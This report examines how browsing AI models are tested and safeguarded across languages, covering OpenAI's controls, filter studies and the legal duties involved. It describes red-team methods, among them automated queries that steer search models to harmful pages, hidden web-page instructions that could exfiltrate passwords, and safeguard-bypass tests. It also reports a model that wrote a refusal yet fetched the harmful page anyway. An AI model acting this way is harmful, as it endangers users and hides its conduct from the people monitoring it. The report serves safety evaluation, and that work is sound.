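|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| German | 5.9% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The last column is probably closest to what a search engine returns, because search engines tend to favour popular sites. However, OBDILCI warns that its list of popular sites is biased towards European languages. None of these counts shows which languages harmful material is in.

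### How well models read other languages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test of a browsing model in several languages. OpenAI had a language model translate difficult questions from science, law, engineering and other expert fields, then compared the browsing model's accuracy across languages. Using the same questions keeps the subject matter constant, but a poor translation can make a model look worse than it is. Translated questions may also be easier to read than real web pages full of slang and local references.

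The strongest models can evidently read most widely used languages well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averaged 93.0% on a second test, which covers English and ten languages of India and includes questions about local culture. Very low scores in one or two languages would barely change an average over 42, and Anthropic says the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The model had no tools in either test, so the scores don't show whether it would search for pages in those languages.

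### Which languages chatbots cite

Audits of the sources chatbots cite give some idea of where they search. In 2025, Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine. For each of five subjects (NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes), one question was neutral, one was slanted, and one demanded sources for a fixed pro-Russian opinion. ISD asked each chatbot all 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 answers.

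Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as state media or a site tied to an intelligence agency. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those demanding sources. Language made much less difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in nine of 60 each in French and German, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These rates do not show how often the chatbots repeated a falsehood, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

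The Russian sources cited in answers to Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English, even though RT has a large Spanish-language service. ChatGPT cited the same English-language RT article, reposted by an Azerbaijani site, in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions.

Chatbots used more Chinese-language sources when asked questions in Mandarin. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. Excluding requests written as if by a propagandist, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. The Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones. However, Copilot answered one Mandarin question by citing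 an English-language site from a network of fake news sites that VIGINUM had linked to Chinese state media employees.

Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between English and Mandarin to the different sources available in each language, but the subject of the claim mattered at least as much. In English, the chatbots repeated 15% of the false claims about the West and 33% of those about Taiwan. In Mandarin, they repeated 25% and 38%. The rate was therefore ten points higher in Mandarin for the West and five points higher for Taiwan, while in English it was 18 points higher for Taiwan than for the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that Taiwan's local news gets little coverage abroad, so Chinese state media fill the space.

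The results for individual chatbots are less reliable. Meta AI's rate of false answers rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, but that is two of 20 answers compared with five of 20. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

An earlier audit of ten chatbots also found no simple divide between English and other languages. NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. These rates are not comparable with the 2026 figures because NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) also counts refusals to answer as failures.

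Neither ISD nor NewsGuard reports the chatbots' search queries, so the language of the searches is unknown. A chatbot could translate a Spanish question into English before searching, or it could search in Spanish and receive English pages because the search engine ranked them higher. The difference matters for obscure material, because an agent that always searches in English will seldom find a document that exists only in Korean, however well it reads Korean.

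### Refusals outside English

Several national AI safety institutes have jointly tested models in different languages. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the first exercise, in 2024, tested a Llama model on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and mainly showed that such testing was feasible. The second covered safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia in testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human annotators judged whether each answer was both safe and relevant.

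On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance was slightly lower in most other languages than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. In that category, acceptance in Japanese, Korean and Swahili fell to about 50% for at least one of the models. On privacy, acceptance was lower in English than in several other languages, about eight points below the highest for one model and 14 for the other.

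Some of the low scores may reflect poor command of the language rather than failure to refuse, because answers also had to be relevant. Vij and colleagues report more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The Kiswahili results also had less independent checking than some others. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya, which annotated the Kiswahili answers, did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

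A larger study found that protection is sometimes weakest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Each configuration responded to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times over. For 22 of the 61, the failure rate was highest in English.

That count makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because it treats several settings of one model as separate cases. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages must be small in absolute terms. Grok's differences were larger, with unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and a check showed that Grok had rarely misunderstood the question. The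 GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but the group now included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. The prompts therefore partly determine which models show the reversal. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers in less widely used languages varied more from one attempt to the next. The institutes' joint test used a single run per language, so its results are probably least reliable in the languages where people know least about the safeguards.

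Developers of current commercial models often publish only a combined figure for all the languages they test. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 99.53% with the one used on Anthropic's consumer site. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, a rate of 63% in one language and 100% in the other six would also average about 94.7%. There is no sign that the results are so uneven, but the combined figure cannot rule it out. All seven languages have plenty of text to train on, so the test provides little evidence about languages with less, such as Yoruba and Javanese.

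### Classifiers outside English

Safety outside English also depends on the classifiers that companies place around a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says it is unclear whether failures in other languages come from the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Developers publish little about their classifiers' accuracy in each language. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers use as judges, which similarly label answers as acceptable or not.

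In the joint test, the judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, it disagreed on at most 5%. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then supplied harmful content. A classifier with the same weakness would miss some of the answers that are most important to block.

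Newer judges seem to do better. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators judge whether 300 answers in ten languages were safe, and their judgments agreed in 93% to 97% of cases. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.96 in English and 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The evaluators read some answers through Google Translate, so translation errors may account for part of the difference. A product's classifier may do worse than GPT-5.2, because it is usually a smaller model that has to work quickly.

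### Testing with pages in several languages

No published experiment appears to have repeated Nawal and colleagues' main test with pages in other languages. Their October 2026 study looked at the language of the request but reused pages from the same English collection.

They had already found a top-scoring English page for all but 24 of their requests, so by that measure pages in other languages could completely answer at most 24 more. This probably understates what those pages could add, because a specialist source in another language might be more accurate than an English page that looks complete. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so English-only tests may underestimate what a model can find.

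A multilingual version would have to vary the language of the request and the language of the page separately, since either could weaken a refusal. Ten languages for each would give 100 combinations, or 32,000 answers per model for every kind of page, not counting runs with no page or an unrelated one. To learn whether the model ever searches for pages in those languages, the researchers would also need to let it search freely and record its queries. Native speakers would have to check the judge in every language, and few of them would also have the expert knowledge needed for weapons or biology.

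Measuring uplift would also require human participants. The Forum calls for web-search baselines in each language, so that researchers compare what a model provides with what, for example, a Korean speaker could find on the Korean web. For someone who doesn't read Korean, the fair comparison is with a search engine and a free translator. A study that gave such a person only English search results would overstate what the model adds.

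### Who needs pages in other languages

Bengali is among the world's most widely spoken languages, but it accounts for 0.1% of websites by W3Techs' count and 1.5% of pages by OBDILCI's. A nurse who reads only Bengali can ask a browsing model a question and get an answer drawn from medical pages in English. An administrator can read a security notice that a supplier published only in Japanese, and a disease-surveillance team can follow local reports of an outbreak before anyone translates them. Researchers who track the Pravda network need to read propaganda in dozens of languages.

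Searching in more than one language could also correct some of the errors that NewsGuard found. Chatbots repeated fewer false claims about the West in English than in Mandarin, so a Mandarin speaker might get a better answer from a model that also checked English sources. For claims about Taiwan, the missing evidence is more likely to be in Taiwan's Chinese-language newspapers, which an English speaker would need the model to read. If a company tried to limit misuse by restricting its model to pages in the user's language, users would lose these corrections, and Bengali speakers' searches would cover only about one website in a thousand.

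## Safeguards on products that browse

A company that runs a browsing model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, block it from certain sites, check its answers and ban people who misuse it. OpenAI has published lists of such controls for two browsing products, deep research and ChatGPT agent, but much less about how well each control works.

### Deep research

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it acknowledged that a model that can search the web might give more detailed help with dangerous activities than its other models. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. The channels were probably already public, so the model mainly saved the tester the work of finding them.

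OpenAI names five controls on disallowed content but describes few of them, so the table relies partly on what the terms usually mean.

| Control | What it acts on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's own decision about how to answer | Requests unlike those in the training |
| Blocklist | Sites or terms, usually before the model reads a page | Harmful pages on sites nobody has listed |
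| Output classifiers | The written answer, which they label as allowed or not | Answers that are harmful only in combination |
| Output filters | The written answer, which they can cut or withhold | Harmful text that doesn't match their rules |
| Abuse monitoring | A user's activity over time | People who need only one answer, or who use several accounts |

None of the five clearly checks the text of a fetched page before the model reads it. OpenAI also mentions an input filter, but doesn't say whether it covers web pages or only what the user types. If it covers only the user's messages, a harmful page on an unlisted site enters the context unchecked. The company then depends on the model's training and the checks at the end.

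To prevent data theft, OpenAI also stops deep research from visiting web addresses it makes up. A web address can carry information to the site it belongs to, so hidden instructions on a page could make the model send a user's password to an attacker. The restriction does not block harmful pages that turn up in an ordinary search.

### Scores for models, not for controls

OpenAI tested deep research on several sets of harmful requests and compared it with earlier models. The table gives the share of answers that were safe.

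| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 98% | not given | 99% | 97% |
| More difficult harmful requests | 80% | 91% | not given | 89% |
| Known ways of getting round safeguards | 89% | not given | 99% | 93% |
| Conversations that had defeated o3-mini | 47% | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| Risky advice, such as planning an attack | 40% | 61% | 68% | 67% |

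Deep research did better than GPT-4o on four of the five tests and worse than o1 on all four tests that include both. It answered 86% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 79% for o1 and 71% for GPT-4o.

The risky-advice test is the most relevant to browsing, because every model had web access when the testers wrote the conversations. A third of deep research's answers were unsafe. When the testers ranked the models' answers by safety, they preferred o3-mini to deep research about 55% of the time, although the automated scores put deep research ahead. Small differences in the table therefore depend on who or what judges the answers.

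These scores compare whole models, so they cannot isolate the effects of the blocklist or the classifiers. OpenAI published a comparison with and without safeguards only for two other risks. In tests of requests for personal information, a version without safeguards responded wrongly to 31% of 55 handwritten prompts, while the released version responded wrongly to 4%. On 200 machine-written prompts, the rate fell from 22% to 2%. These large reductions combine the effects of training and a blocklist.

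The other comparison covered instructions hidden in web pages. Extra training cut the success rate of text attacks from 1.5–4% to almost zero. The public evidence for deep research's defences is therefore stronger for pages with hidden instructions than for pages with harmful information.

### A precaution in biology

OpenAI had rated deep research a Medium risk in biology, while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

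Five months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the ability to operate websites, as High capability in biology and chemistry. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It argued that each recent model had improved a little on the last, and that these small improvements would eventually reach the High threshold without any one of them looking important.

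Browsing accounted for some of the improvement. SecureBio gave the agent ten very difficult questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, some of them answerable only from a single publication. The agent got four right, while the older o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any newer model. But the agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that did not require several sources, so the gain seems to have come from finding and combining papers.

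Seven outside experts who tried a version of the agent without refusals thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These are impressions, since nobody compared the agent's users with people using a search engine.

The High rating activated a set of safeguards built around three categories of biological content:

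- Help with weapons that has hardly any legitimate use, which the model refuses.
- Detailed help with making, altering or spreading an agent that replicates itself, which the model also withholds, even though vaccine researchers may need it.
- General scientific explanation, which the model provides.

With training alone, the model gave safe answers to 88% of the most difficult prompts, written by testers with relevant doctorates, and to 97% of prompts that resembled dangerous requests from real users. o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated High, scored 78% and 91%.

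Two further models check for what the training misses. A fast classifier decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines its category and whether the user may see it. OpenAI set both to catch as much as possible, even though this blocks some legitimate work. The models check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Search queries are among those calls, so the system can stop a dangerous search before the agent retrieves any pages. OpenAI does not specify whether the system also checks the pages the agent retrieves.

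Staff and automated systems also review conversations, ban users who try to create a biological threat, and look for banned people who return under another account. In extreme cases OpenAI may tell the police. These measures rely on an assumption in OpenAI's threat analysis that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months. That is plausible for a virus, the example OpenAI worked through, but less so for simpler weapons. GAO's investigators had their bombing and grid plans in under 12 hours.

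A bombing plan would not have triggered these checks, because the first classifier forwards only biology content. OpenAI rated the agent below High for hacking, so a request for exploit code did not trigger them either. For both subjects, the agent's safeguards were its ordinary training, a list of blocked sites and general monitoring for abuse.

### Access for vetted users

OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. Approved customers would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI considers an applicant's safety and security measures as well as the intended use.

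This resembles the plan for the H5N1 papers, except that a company can decide by itself who qualifies and can withdraw access later. A journal cannot take back a paper once it has sent it out. But scientists at small or little-known laboratories may find it hard to qualify, and they have no obvious way to appeal.

A vetting programme controls access to the model's help, but not to public papers, so vetting is worth the trouble only where the model offers something the papers don't, such as diagnosing a failed experiment.

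### Who decides which sites to block

OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from "certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities" but does not name them. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI (2025) uses lists from outside partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such material. That arrangement works because the material is illegal almost everywhere and has no legitimate readers. No comparable organisation keeps a list of dangerous biology papers, and the dispute over the H5N1 research suggests that people would struggle to agree on what to include.

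Anthropic and OpenAI also let developers who build on their models restrict web searches to chosen sites, and Anthropic lets them block sites too. A hospital could confine its assistant to medical journals, for instance. These settings protect a business from unsuitable sources, but a developer who wants harmful material has no reason to use them.

A published blocklist would be a directory of harmful sites, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But secrecy also makes mistakes hard to find. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's list includes a vulnerability database that administrators need, or omits an obvious extremist archive. A company could publish the categories and the number of sites in each, and let an independent auditor inspect the list itself.

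OpenAI likewise keeps its full report on the agent's biological safeguards private, since the details could help attackers. Its own Safety Advisory Group concluded from that report that the safeguards were sufficient. Readers of the public summary cannot check much of the basis for that conclusion.

After the agent's release, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5. This training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether to refuse the request. In principle, it should suit browsing better, because an innocent question can bring back a dangerous page. It could also let the model give a vaccine researcher a useful general answer where an older model would have refused.

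Claude Fable 5.1 was safer with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site than without one, so a developer who writes a different system prompt may not get the same protection.

### Malicious links in seven products

Outside researchers cannot inspect these controls, but they can test the finished products. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven: ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. They looked for links to phishing pages, scams and malware, so their study is about innocent users being deceived.

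The researchers started with about 24,000 addresses from three public databases of malicious sites. After removing dead links and doubtful cases, they had 325 and drew 100 of these at random. They then wrote queries based on each site, using its address, a list of keywords or an ordinary question.

The products included a malicious link in 47% of their responses. In 34% of all responses, the answer cited such a link without a suitable warning. In the other 13%, the product either warned the user or included the link only in its longer list of sources. Queries that contained the site's address produced more of the most serious failures, while ordinary questions produced slightly fewer.

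These rates do not apply to everyday searches, because every query came from a site that the researchers already knew to be malicious. A more useful comparison is with traditional search, which Luo and colleagues found less safe and less helpful than the AI products. Someone who gave up AI search because of the 47% figure might therefore be worse off.

The failures are still hard to excuse, since the researchers found all 100 sites through public databases. A company that checked its links against the same databases could have caught many of them. New scam sites would get through until somebody reported them. Even so, a blocklist works far better here than for preventing misuse, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to visit a phishing page, while most people who read virology papers are virologists.

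### Harmless answers with harmful links

In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated system, CREST-Search, to write queries meant to lead four OpenAI and Google search models to harmful material. 80.5% of the queries succeeded. In about three-quarters of the successful cases, the written answer was harmless and the harmful material was only on the cited pages.

A control applied only to the answer would miss all of those cases. The pages were probably also available through a search engine, but the model had selected them and presented them as sources.

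The 80.5% figure measures how well the system searches for failures, not how often users encounter them. The best of four older methods reached 11.6%. Ou and colleagues counted a case as harmful if either of two automated detectors flagged it, and such detectors can mistake a news report about violence for violent content. The study covered harassment, hatred, self-harm, sexual material and violence, so its results don't show how often search models cite exploit code or sensitive biology, which would be harder for a detector to recognise.

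### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. Its sources included current and former staff at the main AI companies, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The sources said a high-school student could have followed those answers.

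According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding troubling answers after the release. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. That aim is reasonable, but fewer refusals make the accuracy of the other controls more important.

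OpenAI told the newspaper that it trains its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said most of the queries were about poisons. OpenAI had banned the users but had not told the authorities. It said it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

The bans show that OpenAI's monitoring detected these users, but the users kept any answers they had already received. Losing an account could seriously set back a project that needs months of advice, but someone asking about a poison may need only one good reply. OpenAI's published analysis of the agent concentrated on viruses, and its category for detailed dual-use help covered only self-replicating biological agents, which excludes poisons. Its category for weapons may have covered poisons, but the public summary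 is unclear on this.

It is also unclear how many people received dangerous answers, since "hundreds" refers to those who asked. The published accounts don't show whether ChatGPT had searched the web in these conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell whether blocking certain pages would have helped. The reviewers did not compare the answers with what the same people could have found on their own. Pearl suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than chatbots. That may be true for readers who know which book to trust, but the trials in biology suggest that many beginners don't know this.

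### What the law requires

OpenAI broke no US law by not reporting the cases. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no federal statute requires AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. Whether a user's question would count depends on how the bill defines an incident.

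British law applies more directly to browsing. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content in their results, and to take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that an AI tool counts as a search service if it lets people search more than one website or database, a description that fits a browsing chatbot.

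The duty follows from the search function. In December 2025 Ofcom said that the Act did not cover a chatbot that performs no searches, does not connect users with one another and cannot produce pornography. A company could therefore have duties over a terrorist manual that its chatbot finds online but none, as a search service, over similar instructions that a chatbot without search reproduces from its training data. The duties for adult users also concern illegal content, so they leave out most vulnerability records, biology papers and persuasion research.

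The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

A designated company must assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The assessment covers threats to public security and elections as well as illegal content, so it could include lawful pages that help people do harm. An auditor could also ask to see the blocklists and test results that companies now keep private.

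## What filters catch and what they would need to cover

Companies publish few test results for their filters, but researchers have tested several that anyone can download. A filter for a browsing model can check the user's request, the model's search query, the retrieved page, the request and page together, or the finished answer. At any of these points, it can miss harmful text or block harmless text.

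Many filters give each text a score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

Nawal and colleagues tried one filter, Llama Guard 3, at several of these points, using the requests and pages from their retrieval experiments. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier from Meta with eight billion parameters.

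### Requests and queries

A request that openly asks for something harmful is easy to recognise. Llama Guard flagged the request in 97.1% of 577 test cases without seeing any web page. But these requests came from HarmBench and make little effort to hide their purpose, so the filter would probably catch fewer requests from real users.

A newer classifier did less well on a different test. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter, which Reflection built to review stored conversations. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones, and the next best model caught 66.1%. It caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons and 76.3% of those about hacking. Reflection also wrote the test, so the comparison may favour its own product.

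Developers can also instruct the model not to fetch pages for harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that safety warnings reduced such fetches by an average of 14 percentage points in six open-weight models. Even with the strongest combination of warnings, the models fetched the page for between 6% and 72% of harmful requests. In about a third of harmful fetches, the model wrote a refusal but fetched the page anyway, so a monitor that read only the text would have counted it as a refusal.

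A model that can't fetch web pages may still give harmful answers. Mistral-7B fetched pages for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training.

### Pages

Llama Guard did much worse when it was given only the page. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that fully answered a harmful request, and left 75% of all 1,498 pages unflagged. The 75% figure overstates its failures, because many of those pages were warnings or neutral discussions that a filter should let through. But it also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the harmful act. If there were equal numbers of pages opposing the act and pages fully answering the request, it would block roughly one of the former for every two of the latter.

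Even the 39.4% probably overstates how well the filter recognises dangerous material. Its most common label was for intellectual property, and a quarter of the requests behind these pages were for copyrighted text. The results also vary between tests. When Nawal and colleagues ran the filter again on most of the same pages, it flagged 53.7% of the instructions and 37.0% of the warnings. They don't explain the difference, which may come from how they presented the pages to the filter.

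Giving the model a 400-word summary of each page instead of the full page removed about a third of the rise in harmfulness that retrieval had caused. Giving it only the most relevant passages removed almost none of the rise, presumably because those passages stay closest to the harmful subject.

A larger filter also has limits. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI open-weight model about 15 times the size of Llama Guard to filter either queries or pages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over three test sets.

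| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search, no filter | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Search, filter on queries | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Search, filter on pages | 45.4% | 22.2% |

Both filters brought the rate back to about where it was without search. That is as much as one could expect, because the filters act on what the model reads, and most of these harmful answers did not depend on anything it read.

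### The request and the page together

A virology paper may be harmless in answer to one request and dangerous in answer to another, so it seems sensible for a filter to judge each page together with the request. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard both, it caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs, but only 35.0% when the same pages came with a neutral request.

The filter caught 97.1% of openly harmful requests from the request alone, but it caught fewer when the page was added. When the page looked safe by itself, the filter let through about 22% of the requests it would otherwise have blocked. A developer could avoid this loss by checking each request both with and without the page and blocking it if either check flags it, but this would also block every harmless request that either check wrongly flags.

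The 35.0% includes both risky pages that the filter missed and acceptable pages that it blocked, though Nawal and colleagues treat it as a failure to catch risky pages. When the user's request was neutral, the filter let through 58% of the pages of instructions and blocked 27% of the pages that argued against the harmful act.

The filter raised no false alarms on 488 harmless pairs made from trivia questions and Wikipedia pages, but its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. If the filter wrongly blocked a share *p* of such pairs, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 488 would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 488, or 0.6%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or some 6,000 wrongly blocked readings per million.

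A browsing model may open ten pages for one answer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per page, and if the errors were independent, about 6% of harmless answers would lose at least one source. False alarms could also greatly outnumber correct blocks. If one in every 10,000 pages read were harmful, a million pages would include 100 harmful ones. The filter would block about 86 of these and up to 6,000 harmless pages, or up to about 70 harmless pages for every harmful one.

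Trivia is also among the easiest material for a filter to recognize as harmless. The 27% rate for warnings is a better guide to what would happen to journalists or counter-extremism researchers, who routinely read about harmful subjects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, reports that the same version of Llama Guard caught 85% of violations in another test but wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases, which is 15 times the upper limit from the trivia test.

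### Answers

Filtering the finished answer has the advantage of covering harmful text from both the web and training. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Llama Guard cut the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% with retrieval and from 24.6% to 3.6% without it. They stress that, after filtering, the rate was still 42% higher with retrieval than without it. However, the filter removed a slightly larger share of the harmful answers with retrieval (89%) than without it (85%).

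The false-alarm rate was 21–25% with retrieval, compared with 7–9% without. Every request in this test was harmful, so a false alarm meant blocking a harmless reply, such as a refusal with safety advice, to a harmful request. Replacing that reply with a plain refusal does little damage. The figures don't measure how often the filter would block answers to innocent questions, which matters more to most users.

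Answer filters have improved. Reflection's classifier caught 93.2% of harmful answers while flagging at most 5% of harmless ones, far better than its result on requests. But an answer filter can't detect harm that is only in the linked pages, as in most of Ou and colleagues' successful cases, or a plan that a user assembles from several harmless answers.

Developers can combine filters. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. When the system used OpenAI's o4-mini for the research, these checks raised its success rate against unsafe or defective requests from 32% to 54%. Checking the request contributed 13 percentage points of that gain, and checking the sources contributed fewer than two.

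Source checks may still be useful despite this result. The request check ran first, so any case that a later check would also have caught was counted under the request check. The checks also ran on o4-mini, which recognised only about 12% of bad sources. GPT-5 recognised 35%, the best result of the five models tested, but still missed about two in three.

### Training an agent to search safely

Developers can also train the agent itself to search more safely. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues did this in *SafeSearch*, whose final version appeared in the *Findings* of the EACL conference in 2026. They rewarded two small Qwen models for correct answers to ordinary questions and for safe, helpful answers to harmful requests. They also gave a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one.

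The training reduced harmful answers by more than 70% compared with agents trained only for accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The preprint reported a reduction of over 90%, which only the best single result supports. The published scores give an average reduction of 84% for the larger model and 62% for the smaller one. The next table shows the larger model's averages over three sets of harmful requests.

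| Version of the agent | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 52% | 2.6 |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked | 49% | 2.4 |
| The same, with unsafe pages removed | 51% | 2.5 |
| SafeSearch without the reward for queries | 15% | 2.5 |
| Full SafeSearch | 9% | 2.7 |
| Rewarded only for accuracy and safe answers | 4% | 1.9 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding safe answers, and only a small part came from the reward for safe queries, the paper's main novelty. An agent rewarded for accuracy and safety but not helpfulness was the safest of all, though its safe answers were less helpful because it mostly refused. The query reward seems useful mainly because it lets the agent look up something constructive instead of refusing.

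The trained agent also searched much less. On one set of harmful requests, the share that led to a search fell from 69% to 5%. That is sensible if the agent can still tell a harmful request from a sensitive but legitimate one. The accuracy tests used general-knowledge questions, which don't test well whether the agent would still search when a virologist asks a legitimate question.

Zhan and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the open web, and their models had only three and seven billion parameters. The training worked less well when Shen and colleagues repeated it on another family of models. Compared with training only for accuracy, it reduced harmful answers by about 65% for Qwen but only 44% for Llama. On Llama, filtering an ordinary agent's queries led to a lower rate of harmful answers than the SafeSearch training did. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method,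 so an independent test would be useful.

### Unreliable pages and innocent users

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the name *SafeSearch* differently, for a set of 300 tests that each add one unreliable, machine-written page to genuine search results for a harmless question. The added pages corrupted 90.5% of the answers from the most vulnerable system, a simple search system using GPT-4.1-mini. Reasoning models and systems built for long research were generally more resistant.

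Misinformation did more damage than the other four risks tested, which included hidden instructions and advertising. A false claim about a recent event contains nothing that looks dangerous, so there is little in it for a classifier trained to recognise harmful content to detect. Reminding the models that sources might be unreliable helped only a little.

Every test supplied a bad page, so the 90.5% measures vulnerability when such a page is present. To see how often search results change answers in practice, Dong and colleagues asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without Google Search. Search changed the answer in 46 cases, mostly by making the model more accepting of risky treatments.

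Labelling sources suits this problem better than blocking them. Huang and colleagues' system scores each source from 1 to 5 for authority, helpfulness and timeliness, and passes the scores to the model that writes the report. A label naming the government behind a propaganda site would help the reader even when the article is accurate. But the model would have to pass that label on to the reader, and the models in the Harvard audit almost never identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

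### Matching the control to the material

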